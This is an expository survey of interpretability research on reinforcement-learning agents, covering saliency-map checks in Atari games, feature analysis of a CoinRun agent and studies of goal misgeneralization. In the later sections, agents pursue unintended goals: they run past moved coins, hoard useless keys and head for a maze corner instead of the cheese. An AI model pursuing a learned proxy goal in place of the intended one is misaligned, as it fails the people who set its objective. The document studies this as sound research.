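Yona and Greenfeld (2021) showed in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the outcome of the scrambling check depends on the images. They built pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed the check on these pictures because it highlighted the right object for the trained network and gave a visibly different map for a random one. Failing the original check therefore does not prove that a method is useless for every task. A pass is also only weak evidence that a method is accurate, since a map can depend on the weights and still misrepresent what they do.

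Huber and colleagues applied the scrambling check to 1,000 game states from each of their four games. Three methods passed without difficulty:

- Occlusion sensitivity covers one small patch at a time and records the change in the chosen action's Q-value.
- RISE covers the picture with many random masks and gives each pixel credit for the Q-values obtained while it was visible.
- SARFA, described earlier, scores changes that are specific to the chosen action.

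LIME divides the picture into patches of similar pixels, deletes different combinations of them, and fits a simple model to the results. It passed on two of the three measures of similarity between maps. On the third, which compares edges, its maps barely changed, probably because LIME uses the same patches before and after scrambling, so their borders don't move.

The blurring score of Greydanus and colleagues did worst. Its maps hardly depended on the output layer, which most directly influences the choice of action, until Huber and colleagues scored only the chosen action. Replacing the blur with black circles made little difference. These results support Puri and colleagues' objection to the score, and they mean that at least some of the problem was in the maps rather than in how people read them.

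### Uncovering the picture

The second part of the benchmark tests whether the pixels that a map marks as important actually affect the agent's output. In the *insertion metric*, the agent starts with a completely covered picture. The researchers uncover 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2 per cent of the picture, in the order given by the map. If the map is right, the output for the chosen action should rise early, which makes the area under its curve large. A map of random numbers provides a baseline.

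A DQN agent, however, has two outputs worth measuring, because a Q-value combines how good the present state is with how good the action is compared with the alternatives. Huber and colleagues used the Q-value itself to measure the first and subtracted the average Q-value over all actions to measure the second. They call this difference the *advantage*, a term with a slightly different meaning in policy-gradient training.

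Suppose three actions have Q-values of 10, 9 and 8. The first has an advantage of 10 − 9 = 1. If uncovering the displayed score raises all three Q-values by 5, the first action's Q-value becomes 15 but its advantage is still 1. The score changes how much reward the agent expects but not which action it prefers. A saliency map that marks the score is therefore right as an explanation of the expected reward but wrong as an explanation of the agent's choice of action.

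The results follow this division. The table gives the average areas when the covered part of the picture is black. Figures can be compared within each half of a row.

| Game | Q-value: occlusion | Q-value: SARFA | Q-value: random map | Advantage: occlusion | Advantage: SARFA | Advantage: random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 3.08 | 0.83 | 0.53 | 1.23 | 1.70 | 0.06 |
| Frostbite | 5.65 | 1.53 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 1.22 | 0.16 |
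| Space Invaders | 1.01 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Breakout | 3.16 | 1.97 | 2.13 | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.07 |

In every game, occlusion did better than SARFA on the Q-value but worse on the advantage. In Breakout, unlike the other games, versions of LIME did best on both. In Ms. Pac-Man, none of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues inspected marked the displayed score, while maps from the other methods often did. This difference makes sense if the score helps the agent predict its reward but not choose a direction.

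The ranking also depended on what covered the picture. In Ms. Pac-Man, SARFA's advantage result fell from 1.70 with black covering to −0.74 with random pixel values, below the random map's −0.22. Building the SARFA maps with blur instead of black raised the result for random covering to 1.12 but lowered the result for black covering to 0.23. In the main comparison with random covering, the random map had the highest average advantage result in Frostbite and Space Invaders. Results also varied greatly between states, so small differences between methods mean little.

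Huber and colleagues tried 4,918 combinations of settings and, for each method, kept the best one that took no more than about three seconds per map. Even so, no method did well on all four versions of the metric. The problem also arises outside games. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, notes that such evaluations can be affected by the size of the altered regions, what replaces them and which output the researcher measures.

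A map therefore shows something more specific than what was important to the agent. For instance, an occlusion map made with black patches shows which objects affect the predicted reward when they vanish into Ms. Pac-Man's black background. Huber and colleagues advise researchers to choose their question first, then a method that fits it. They also warn against adjusting the settings until the maps look reasonable, because this can produce convincing maps that do not match the network.

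### Maps as a source of hypotheses

Atrey and colleagues still saw a use for saliency maps, as a source of hypotheses to test by experiment. A map used this way doesn't have to be right every time, because the experiments will expose its mistakes. This defence is reasonable, but it depends on how good the hypotheses are and whether anyone runs the experiments.

Saliency maps have had some successes. The three tested claims in Atrey's survey held up, and maps that didn't highlight the ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man led Greydanus and colleagues to the missing penalty in the rewards. The recoloured bricks are the best example. Beylier and colleagues designed their procedure partly in response to Atrey's criticisms, averaging over many frames and agents instead of interpreting a few striking pictures. But researchers have to decide beforehand which objects to measure, and totals for single objects can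 hide relations such as distance or speed. The hypothesis about Amidar's enemies concerned such a relation.

A saliency map can mark an object that an agent uses without showing how the agent uses it. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), maps of DQN agents playing Pong marked the ball and both paddles. When the researchers hid the opponent, an agent that had easily beaten it could no longer return the ball. The agent had probably learned to locate the ball using the opponent's paddle, which tends to move with the ball. The map alone would more naturally suggest that the agent watches the opponent in order to send the ball past it, but an agent that used the opponent only for aiming should still have been able to hit the ball.

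The defence also assumes that maps lead to better hypotheses than watching the agent or reading the rules would. The hint-pixel study with 31 students is some evidence for this, but it involved only one isolated cue. Maps can also lead researchers away from a good hypothesis. The gradient maps of Lapuschkin and colleagues' Breakout agents would have done so, because they never marked the tunnel.

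Meanwhile, the experiments have become easier to run. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) describes HackAtari, a tool that changes Atari games as they run by rewriting values in the console's memory. It offers more than 224 variations across more than 33 games, with almost no loss of speed. Most make the game simpler, so a person should play at least as well as before. A researcher can run an agent through all the variations of a game and see which ones make it play worse, with or without a saliency map to suggest where to start. Saliency maps are then most useful when there are too many possible changes to try, or when nobody has thought of the relevant one.

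### An Atari console as an answer key

All these checks are indirect, because nobody knows what the correct map of a trained network would look like. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) try to get round this by offering the Atari console itself as the object to explain. Its processor, memory and graphics chip are complicated enough to be hard to explain, but engineers know exactly how they work. The idea comes from a 2017 study in which Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a closely related processor. They found structure that looked meaningful but did not recover how the processor was organised.

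Gradient methods need a system whose output changes smoothly, but a digital machine's output changes in steps. Maier and colleagues therefore wrote two emulators, programs that imitate the console, and gave each a second way of carrying out the same operations. To read a byte of memory, for example, the program multiplies the wanted byte by 1 and every other byte by 0, then adds up the results. This gives the same answer as an ordinary read and can be differentiated. Where the machine makes a yes-or-no decision, the program makes the exact decision when running forwards and uses the slope of a smooth curve when computing gradients. The researchers proved that the smooth version computes the same values as the ordinary one. On all 64 games they tested, both emulators matched the reference emulator in every byte of memory and every pixel.

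Maier and colleagues then asked how the joystick affects the screen in Space Invaders. Pushing it right moves the player's cannon, so the correct answer is known. But the cannon's position is a whole number, and a very small change in the input does not change it. The ordinary gradient is therefore zero everywhere, and a map based on it would wrongly show no effect from the joystick. When they inserted a smooth approximation of the cannon's position, all of the gradient for "right" fell on the cannon. Working backwards from a rightward movement of the cannon gave +35.7 for "right", −35.7 for "left" and 0 for "up" and "down".

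This shows that a researcher can check whether a gradient map is correct on the emulator. It is weaker evidence that gradients can uncover an unknown mechanism, because the researchers already knew where the gradient broke down and what to replace it with. They have not yet compared saliency methods on the emulator or studied a trained agent. The known mechanism is how joystick input changes the screen. A saliency map of an agent concerns how the agent chooses joystick input from what is on the screen, using a network that nobody designed by hand, so a method that works well on the emulator could still fail on that network.

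## A CoinRun player: finding the objects a network detects

Even an accurate saliency map scores only parts of the input picture, so researchers have to guess what the hidden layers compute. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) scored the activations of a hidden layer instead. They found channels that respond to particular objects in CoinRun and measured how each channel affects the agent's prediction of success. They then disabled some of these channels to see which hazards would kill the agent.

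The CoinRun player has to avoid buzzsaws, moving enemies and lava pits on its way to the coin. The game's levels are randomly generated, like the mazes. Hilton and colleagues trained their agent with PPO for about 2 billion time steps. The agent has no memory and receives one 64×64 frame at a time, so the game shows the player's horizontal and vertical speed through the shades of two grey squares in the top left corner. The only reward comes from reaching the coin, so the value function estimates the probability of finishing the level, slightly discounted for the time it will take.

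The network has five convolutional layers instead of the 12 the researchers might have used. This concentrated the object detectors in the third layer, whereas a deeper network spread them over several. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* later reused the design for another game, Heist.

### Grouping channels into features

The third layer has 32 channels. Several channels may respond to the same object, and a single channel may respond to several objects. *Non-negative matrix factorization* (NMF) approximates the activations by combining a smaller set of patterns.

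Hilton and colleagues ran a few thousand frames through the network and arranged the layer's activations in a large table X. Each row of X is one position in one frame, and each column is a channel. NMF approximates this table as a product of two smaller ones,

X ≈ WH,

choosing W and H to make the squared errors as small as possible without using any negative numbers. Each row of H is a *feature*, a fixed mixture of channels. Each row of W gives the amount of each feature at one position. Here is an invented example with four positions, three channels and two features:

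```
     X              W           H

 2   1   0        1   0
 4   2   0   =    2   0   ×   2   1   0
 0   1   3        0   1       0   1   3
 2   2   3        1   1
```

Suppose the first feature marks coins and the second marks buzzsaws. The second position has twice as much of the coin feature as the first position. The last position has some of each feature, and its activations are the sum (2, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 3) = (2, 2, 3). The middle channel responds to both objects, so you could not tell them apart from its feature map alone.

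This example factorizes exactly, but real activations factorize only approximately, and the researcher has to choose the number of features. Because no entry is negative, features can add up but never cancel each other. The method doesn't use each row's position in the frame, so nothing in it favors compact objects.

Most features in the CoinRun network were close to single channels, so NMF did less grouping than in the example and mainly picked out the channels that mattered most.

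### Labels from example images

To find out what a feature responds to, Hilton and colleagues collected the image patches where it was strongest, limiting how many could come from any one position. A person then looked at the patches and labeled the feature. The labels for 16 features included "coin", "buzzsaw obstacle" and "short left-facing wall", but also "buzzsaw obstacle or platform" and "left end of platform or bottom/right of screen?".

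Such labels describe only the strongest responses. All the example patches for "buzzsaw obstacle or platform" contain buzzsaws, yet the feature often responds to platforms with no buzzsaw nearby. The researchers also made a display of the strongest example at each screen position. It shows that the coin feature also responds to the white square that appears in the top left corner when the player is moving right at full speed.

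The usual alternative is to start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the feature responds strongly. This often produces recognisable shapes for image classifiers, but it produced shapeless clouds of colour for the CoinRun agent, even after the researchers retrained the network with randomly generated graphics and noise added to the images. They suspect that CoinRun requires little visual ability. A few pixels in the right arrangement may be enough to identify a buzzsaw, and a network that relies on them can respond unpredictably to images unlike any in the game.

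### Measuring a feature's effect on the value function

A feature may respond reliably to coins and still make no difference to the output. To measure its effect, Hilton and colleagues split the network at the third layer. If a stands for that layer's activations, the rest of the network computes the value estimate F(a). A simple score multiplies each activation by the derivative of F with respect to it, but the derivative describes only very small changes around the present activations. *Integrated gradients* averages the derivative over a straight path from zero to a:

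attribution = a × ∫₀¹ ∇F(αa) dα,

where the multiplication is done separately for each activation. In practice the researchers averaged over ten points on the path. The attributions add up to F(a) − F(0), so they divide the difference between the value estimate and its baseline among the activations.

Suppose the later layers compute

F = 0.80 + 0.10 × min(coin, 1) − 0.05 × saw,

and the activations are coin = 2 and saw = 1. The value estimate is 0.85. The coin term has reached its maximum, so its derivative is zero and the simple score gives the coin no credit at all. Along the path from zero, the derivative is 0.10 for the first half and 0 for the second, an average of 0.05. Multiplying by the activation of 2 gives the coin +0.10. The buzzsaw gets −0.05, and the two add up to the 0.05 by which the estimate exceeds its baseline of 0.80.

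The same calculation works for the policy if F is the network's score for an action, such as "jump". The result depends on the baseline, for which Hilton and colleagues used zero activations because F(0) was of the same order as the average value estimate.

For their final display, they applied NMF to the attributions instead of the activations, so that it would select features that affect the value function. Because attributions can be negative and NMF does not allow negative values, they split each row in two, one for the positive parts and one for the sizes of the negative parts. They used only four features, which corresponded to buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and the player or enemies moving right.

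The attributions were concentrated in very few places. In one frame, ten combinations of position and feature accounted for more than 80 per cent of the total. Their signs were mostly sensible, positive for coins and negative for enemies, but a buzzsaw sometimes had a positive score right beside a negative one. Hilton and colleagues suspect that when objects usually appear together, the network can split the credit between them arbitrarily. If a coin and a long wall always mark the end of a level, and reaching the end should raise the estimate by 2 points, the network can add 1 for each, or just as well add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall.

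### Failed levels and false detections

The trained agent failed about 1 level in 200. Hilton and colleagues examined some of these failures frame by frame. In one, the player was in mid-air when a moving enemy passed in front of a buzzsaw and hid it. The agent kept moving right, and the saw reappeared too late to avoid. In another, the platform below the player dropped out of view during a jump, and the player did not move far enough to land on it. Both failures were largely due to the agent's lack of memory. In a third, the agent pressed "down", which can cancel a jump, but the player was standing on a box and stepped off it onto an enemy.

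The researchers chose these examples because they were clear, so the examples don't show how many failures have such simple explanations. The hidden buzzsaw explanation is easy to believe because the video shows that the saw was hidden. A direct test would be to redraw the same frame with the saw in front of the enemy and check whether the agent still moved right.

To find errors in the value function, the researchers searched for moments when the estimate changed without good reason. They used *generalized advantage estimation*, which adds up the prediction errors that follow an action and gives later ones less weight:

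δₜ = rₜ + γVₜ₊₁ − Vₜ and Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …,

with γ = 0.999 and λ = 0.95. Here r is the reward, scaled so that the coin is worth 1, and V is the value estimate. If V jumps to 0.98 for a single frame and then returns to 0.95, the error on the way back is 0.999 × 0.95 − 0.98, or about −0.03, although nothing has happened in the game.

One such jump, from 95 to 98 per cent, came when a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, activated the coin feature. In another case, the estimate fell from 94 to 85 per cent when the grey-blue player, crouching against a mottled background, activated the buzzsaw feature. Hilton and colleagues called these "hallucinations", and they were too brief to affect what the agent did.

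The second explanation is less certain. The same frame contained a real buzzsaw, and most features had large positive and negative attributions at once. A sizeable part of the total attribution also lay outside the displayed features. The researchers had no good explanation for this.

### Blinding the agent to a hazard

So far the evidence consists of labels written by people and scores computed from gradients. Hilton and colleagues tested two of the labels by changing the network's weights so that the next layer no longer received the labeled feature.

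If v is the feature's mixture of channels, any set of activations a at one position contains a certain amount of v. Multiplying by the matrix

P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²

removes that amount and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. The researchers built P into the weights of the fourth layer, so the edit applies permanently, at every position in every frame.

With the invented coin feature v = (2, 1, 0), the edit changes the activations of a pure coin to (0, 0, 0). It also changes the buzzsaw's activations from (0, 1, 3) to (−0.4, 0.8, 3), because the two features share the middle channel. In the real network the features were close to single channels, so they overlapped little and the edit amounted to disconnecting one channel from the next layer.

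The researchers then ran each network on 10,000 levels and recorded what killed the player. The last row gives the results for the unedited network on levels with invisible buzzsaws.

| Levels failed because of | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
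| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original network, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the buzzsaw feature multiplied deaths by buzzsaw by about 34 and did not increase any other kind. This is much better evidence than the label, which describes only what the feature responds to, because the edit tests a prediction about which deaths should increase. Simply damaging the network or removing a general signal for danger would have increased all of them. The result also shows that the policy uses the buzzsaw feature, since deaths depend on the policy. This was not certain beforehand, because Hilton and colleagues had selected the features by their effect on the value function, and the policy and value function can indicate different targets in this game.

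The second edit was less precise. Deaths from left-moving enemies rose about 29-fold, but deaths from right-moving ones also rose about eightfold, from 12 levels to 97. Hilton and colleagues note that enemies can turn round, so the agent may have failed to avoid an enemy that was moving left but had turned right by the time they collided. The feature may also help detect enemies that move right, and the results in the table are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

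The first edit did not make the agent completely blind to buzzsaws either. If it had, the failure rate should have been close to the 32 per cent for invisible buzzsaws, but it was less than half that. Repeating the edit on further features made the agent about 50 per cent blind to buzzsaws before its other skills suffered. The edits therefore show that the policy depends on the feature, but the network must also have other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

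### The coin feature outside its usual place

Hilton and colleagues did not report a similar edit for the coin feature, and its label turned out to be the most misleading. Their published network runs past a coin that is not at the end of the level, as do the agents that other researchers trained later, even though the feature's positive attributions suggest that the agent values coins.

Langosco and colleagues compared their own CoinRun agent's value estimates on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, but the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. When every coin in training stands beside a wall, a positive score for coins is therefore weak evidence that a network responds to the coin itself. The result doesn't refute the attributions for Hilton's network, which is a different network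 and did react to a coin-like shape next to a wall.

Langosco's team also applied Hilton's tools to levels with moved coins. Coins now appeared in several features, mixed with buzzsaws or coloured ground, and no feature picked them out regardless of their surroundings. But the team selected the features using the new levels, so they might have missed a coin feature that had only a weak effect there. These levels also lacked the painted speed squares that Hilton's network had been trained with.

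*200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in interpretability, includes the question of whether anyone can extend these techniques to predict the agent's failure in advance. This would be hard to do using only the original levels, because a coin detector and an end-of-level detector would highlight nearly the same frames.

### The diversity hypothesis

Hilton and colleagues found clear features only in the third layer, and only in networks trained on many levels. The third layer detects objects, and CoinRun randomises their arrangement. The graphics, however, come from a small fixed set, and the earlier layers seemed to contain memorised combinations of colours. The rules of the game never change, and the later layers contained mixtures of objects that were hard to interpret.

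This led the researchers to the *diversity hypothesis*: interpretable features tend to appear at a given level of abstraction if, and only if, the training examples are varied enough at that level. The "only if" half makes sense because if a network can succeed by memorising its training levels, training doesn't push it to learn features that apply to new ones. The "if" half is looser. Variety encourages general features, but they must also be useful for the task, and a person may not be able to recognise them.

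To test the hypothesis, they trained networks on seven different numbers of levels, from 100 to 100,000, with two networks for each number. Two researchers independently judged eight features from every network without being told how many levels it had trained on. A feature counted as interpretable if it consistently picked out the same objects and its attributions made sense. The table gives averages over the two networks, and the interpretability scores are also averaged over the two judges.

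| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable | Range of the four judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% | 70–96% |

All 14 networks completed more than 99 per cent of their own training levels, so training performance did not reveal the difference. In a network trained on 100 levels, the value estimate rose smoothly towards the end of each level and the features focused on irrelevant background objects. The network had apparently memorised how many steps were left.

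The trend is large, but the judgements are rough. For one of the networks trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5 per cent of the features interpretable and the other 8.75 per cent. The researchers could also guess which networks had trained on few levels, because those networks' value estimates rose so smoothly. They stopped the evaluations once they thought the trend was clear, which made them more likely to find one.

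The scoring rule is also a problem, because it creates part of the link between interpretability and performance on new levels. Judges were to mark a feature down if background objects affected the value estimate, and a network that has memorised its levels relies on the background. Training on more levels also improved performance on new ones, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of variety from the effect of learning a general skill. Hilton and colleagues called the results illustrative and the hypothesis "highly unproven".

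### Later evidence on diversity

Small artificial networks show a similar change. In Anthropic's *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, networks trained on little data store individual examples, while those trained on more data store general features. A later note in the Transformer Circuits Thread reports that the networks memorise with up to about 1,000 examples and learn general features with more than about 10,000, but that what they do in between is unclear. The resemblance to the CoinRun figures is probably a coincidence, since a level contains many different frames. These experiments support the idea that memorising networks lack general features, but they varied the amount of data and did not test whether variety at one level of abstraction produces features at that level.

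Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, offers a possible counterexample. He trained networks to predict CoinRun's reward from two successive frames, using about 900,000 transitions from nearly 10,000 episodes. The networks predicted the reward accurately on held-out data. To do so in general, they would need to detect whether the player has reached the coin, so Filan used linear probes to look for the distance between player and coin. Even on frames where the coin was clearly visible, the best probe had a squared error of 0.86, compared with 1.83 for always guessing the average.

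A probe can miss information stored in an unexpected form, but the networks' predictions also failed on altered inputs. Filan edited 16 transitions in which the player reaches the coin, placing the coin above the player so that the player jumps up to it. The correct reward was still 10, but the two networks predicted 0.15 and 0.3 on average. When Filan gave the networks frames of random pixels, the first network's predictions averaged 7.3 if the two frames differed and 9.9 if they were identical. The second network's predictions averaged 40.1 for differing frames and 70.5 for identical ones, although no transition in the game is worth more than 10.

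These networks learned from labelled examples and never chose an action, so they are not a direct test of Hilton's claim about agents. Distance is also a relation between two objects, whereas the CoinRun features detect single objects. The result counts against a broad version of the hypothesis, in which varied levels are enough to make a network learn the concepts a person would use for the task. It is compatible with the narrower version, because CoinRun varies the route to the coin much more than the coin's surroundings. A network can therefore predict the reward in the training levels without a general concept of reaching the coin.

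## A mouse trained with the cheese always in one corner

In ordinary CoinRun levels, an agent that pursues the coin behaves the same way as one that just runs to the end. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on such levels, then tested them on levels where the two goals require different moves. They ran similar experiments with mazes and with a game of keys and chests.

The agents were convolutional networks without memory. The researchers trained each one with PPO for 200 million time steps, which took about 30 hours on one graphics processor. The agents first saw altered levels in the test, unless the researchers had deliberately included some in training.

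### Moving the coin

In the CoinRun test levels, the coin was at a random reachable spot instead of at the end of the level. The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end.

Langosco and colleagues counted the levels where the agent died or got stuck separately from those where it reached the end without the coin, which they treated as goal misgeneralization. Some coins lie on the route, so even an agent that ignored them would collect a few. The researchers estimated how many by making the coin invisible. The agent missed visible coins less often than invisible ones, so seeing a coin influenced it somewhat, and saying that it "ignores the coin" is slightly too strong.

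They then trained further agents with the coin placed at random in some levels. Doing this in just 2 per cent of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and higher percentages reduced it further. Only these levels can push the agent towards the coin, since the others reward both goals equally.

### Keys and chests

In the third game, the agent moves through a maze with keys and locked chests. Opening a chest uses up one key and earns a reward, while picking up a key earns none. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful, and an agent that valued keys for their own sake would have done well. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless.

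In the test, the agent collected all the keys before it opened the last chest, although the detour only delayed its reward. Sometimes it then spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen, while chests remained unopened. An agent that had only learned to collect keys before opening chests would have no reason to do that. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to value keys because they appear more often than rewards, which makes them an easier target to learn.

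### A wrong goal or a lost skill

So far, someone has to watch the agent and judge that it looks purposeful. Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test, which compares two explanations of a path τ through a maze. In one, an *agent* is heading for a particular square and makes occasional random moves. In the other, a *device* follows a fixed table that lists an action for each thing it might find directly in front of it. Each explanation is an average over many possible goals R or tables d:

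p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R) and p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d),

where η is the weight that each goal or table has before anyone has seen the path. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new setting and the agent explanation still fits its paths better on average.

The researchers tried this on scripted paths in a 20 × 20 grid. After the goal had moved, paths that led straight to its old position had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent, the same as paths that led to its new position. For paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route, the probability was only 0.07. So the definition works for clear cases, but it has not been much use for real networks because the sums quickly become too large to compute.

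### Fifteen mice

Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse with the cheese always in the top-right corner. When they moved the cheese elsewhere, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. They then varied how far from the corner the cheese could be during training. Later work used fifteen of the resulting networks. For each n from 1 to 15, the nth network trained with the cheese on a random open square within the top-right n × n squares.

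When n = 1, the cheese is always in the corner. When n = 5, the corner is only one of the squares in the region where the cheese might be, so a mouse that just went to the corner would often miss it. The researchers were somewhat surprised to find that the mice kept using the corner as a target until the region was quite large, although the mice reached the cheese more often as n grew.

Mini and colleagues later examined the same networks. The mice with n = 1 and n = 2 never went after cheese outside the top-right 5 × 5 squares. The n = 5 mouse reached it in 71.4 per cent of the mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. Peli and Alex, who co-wrote the paper, mention in a post about their statistics that even the n = 15 mouse sometimes went to the corner. This is striking because a 15 × 15 region covers the whole of any maze up to that size, so that mouse had seen many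 mazes in which the cheese could be anywhere. The post is part of *Interpreting a Maze-Solving Network*, a series that Alex collected under the pen name TurnTrout (2023).

Lack of training or capacity is an unlikely explanation. The networks reached the cheese in nearly every training episode, and so did a version with a quarter of the channels in each layer.

### The decision square

Mini and colleagues focused on the n = 5 mouse, which goes to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others. They wanted to know whether the maze determines where the mouse goes.

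The mouse always starts at the bottom left, and its shortest paths to the cheese and to the corner usually share their first part. The *decision square* is where they separate. Here are two invented mazes, with S for the start, D for the decision square, C for the cheese, T for the top-right corner and # for walls:

```
   maze A                  maze B

. . . # . . T           . . . # . . T
. # . # . # #           . # # # . # #
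. # . # . . .           . . D . . . .
. # # # . # #           . # . # # # .
. . . . D . .           . # . # . . .
. # # # # # .           . # . # # # .
S . . # C . .           S # . . C # .
```

In maze A, a mouse heading for either target goes up two squares and right four to the decision square, D. There it continues right for the cheese or turns up for the corner. In maze B, the mouse goes up four squares and right two to D, then turns down for the cheese or continues right for the corner. The moves before D are the same for both targets, so they don't show which one the mouse is heading for. If the cheese lies on the way to the corner, the maze has no decision square and can't be used to distinguish the two targets.

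The two mazes differ in one respect that will matter below:

| Distance | Maze A | Maze B |
|---|---|---|
| Decision square to cheese, in steps | 6 | 6 |
| Decision square to corner, in steps | 6 | 6 |
| Cheese to corner, in a straight line | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Decision square to cheese, in a straight line | 2 | 4.5 |

In maze A, the cheese is two squares below the mouse, behind a wall that the mouse has to walk around.

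### Predicting the choice

Mini and colleagues ran the mouse once in each of 10,000 random mazes. They discarded the mazes without a decision square and those with the cheese in the top-right 5 × 5 squares, where it had been in training. This left 5,239 rollouts. For each one they recorded whether the mouse reached the cheese, along with 11 measurements of the maze, mostly distances.

They then fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability:

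P(cheese) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)).

A negative weight w means that the mouse is less likely to reach the cheese when the measurement x is large. The researchers fitted the weights on 80 per cent of the rollouts, tested the predictions on the other 20 per cent, and averaged over ten random splits.

Six of the measurements did better on their own than always guessing "cheese", which is right 71.4 per cent of the time. Many of them overlap, however, and in a regression with overlapping measurements even the sign of a weight can be misleading. The researchers therefore kept only the three whose weights stayed negative over 2,000 random splits. Together these predicted the outcome with 82.4 per cent accuracy. Leaving one out had the following effect:

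| Measurements used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All three | 82.4% |
| Without the straight line from cheese to corner | 75.9% |
| Without the steps from decision square to cheese | 81.9% |
| Without the straight line from decision square to cheese | 81.7% |
| None (always guess "cheese") | 71.4% |

The regression makes a little over a third fewer errors than always guessing the same outcome. It is hard to know how much better any prediction could be, because the mouse picks its moves at random according to the policy's probabilities. It might reach the cheese on one run and miss it on the next in the same maze.

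This randomness also affects the measurement. A long path offers more chances for a wrong turn, so a mouse could miss distant cheese more often even if it had no preference for the corner. Peli and Alex therefore edited mazes by hand and looked at the probability of the first step towards the cheese. When they lengthened the path but kept every straight-line distance the same, that probability reliably fell, so the number of steps does influence the choice.

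### Distances through walls

The effect of straight-line distance is more surprising, because a mouse cannot walk through walls. If the mouse attached one fixed value to the cheese and another to the corner, and discounted each for the time needed to get there, mazes A and B would offer it the same choice, since both targets are six steps away in both mazes. If the mouse is more likely to go for the cheese in maze A, it cannot be making this calculation. Discounting would also have little effect at the rate used in training, because ten extra steps lower the value of the cheese by only 1 per cent.

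Mini and colleagues conclude that the cheese attracts the mouse more strongly when it is nearby in the image, even after they control for path length. This would be a natural result of using convolutional layers, which combine pixels that are near each other. Two objects on either side of a thin wall can affect the same activation early in the network, while following a winding corridor takes many more operations.

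The evidence for this particular effect is thin, though. The straight-line distance to the cheese and the number of steps have a correlation of 0.886, so the regression has little to separate them with. When Peli and Alex repeated the analysis on a second batch of 10,000 runs, dropping the straight-line distance cost no accuracy at all. Their hand-made edits that changed it gave mixed results, and they describe their belief in the effect as weak. Among the 13 networks with n from 3 to 15, the weight was negative in nine, zero in three and positive in one. (One table in the paper by Mini and colleagues also gives a positive weight for the n = 5 mouse, but the text says that the sign never changed, and Peli and Alex print the same number with a minus.)

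The evidence is stronger for the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner. Leaving it out lowers accuracy by 6.5 percentage points, and its weight was negative in all 13 networks. The number of steps from the decision square to the corner, used alone, predicted slightly worse than constant guessing. This is odd if the mouse weighs the cheese against the corner, because the distance to the corner should then matter too. So the simple discounting account is probably wrong even if the effect in mazes A and B isn't real.

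### Several goals or one rough rule

Mini and colleagues describe the mouse as having several goals that depend on context. They argue that a few features of the maze predict where it goes, so it does not pick a target at random. This is true but rules out very little, because the policy is a fixed function of the picture. Any such function will depend on features of the maze, whether the policy contains two goals, one goal or a collection of habits.

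For example, the mouse might follow a single rule such as "go up and to the right, but turn towards cheese if there is some nearby". Such a rule would work in almost every training maze and produce much the same statistics. The network may also be worse at detecting cheese far from the corner, where cheese never appeared in training, so the mouse could miss that cheese without having a second goal. Some of the mouse's behaviour looks more like a rough rule than a goal. In some mazes it reaches neither target, and in others it heads for the top right but stops short of the corner.

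Peli and Alex prefer to think of the network as a coalition of learned drives, which they call shards. Each drive has more influence in situations like those where it used to bring reward. On this view, the cheese drive weakens as the cheese gets further from the mouse and from the corner, because the cheese was close to both in training. They also offer a rival account with a single fixed set of values. The mouse gains a little on every turn from being near the corner and a fixed amount from the cheese, and it doesn't take into account that eating the cheese ends the episode. They doubt this account would fit the numbers, but they did not test it.

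One way to decide would be to follow the mouse through a maze and see whether its priorities change as it moves. A mouse with one fixed set of values should rank the two targets consistently from every square. The regression cannot test this because it uses only one decision per maze. Peli and Alex suspect that the mouse's ranking is inconsistent.

It is still useful to describe the mouse as having several goals, because it can travel a long way to either target through mazes it has never seen. Showing that the network has a separate mechanism for each goal would require weakening the cheese's influence inside the network and checking that the mouse is still drawn to the corner.

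### Choosing training levels by regret

To reduce goal misgeneralization, Langosco and colleagues moved the coin or the cheese in some training levels. But they already knew which wrong goal to guard against. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) tested a way to find useful training levels without that knowledge.

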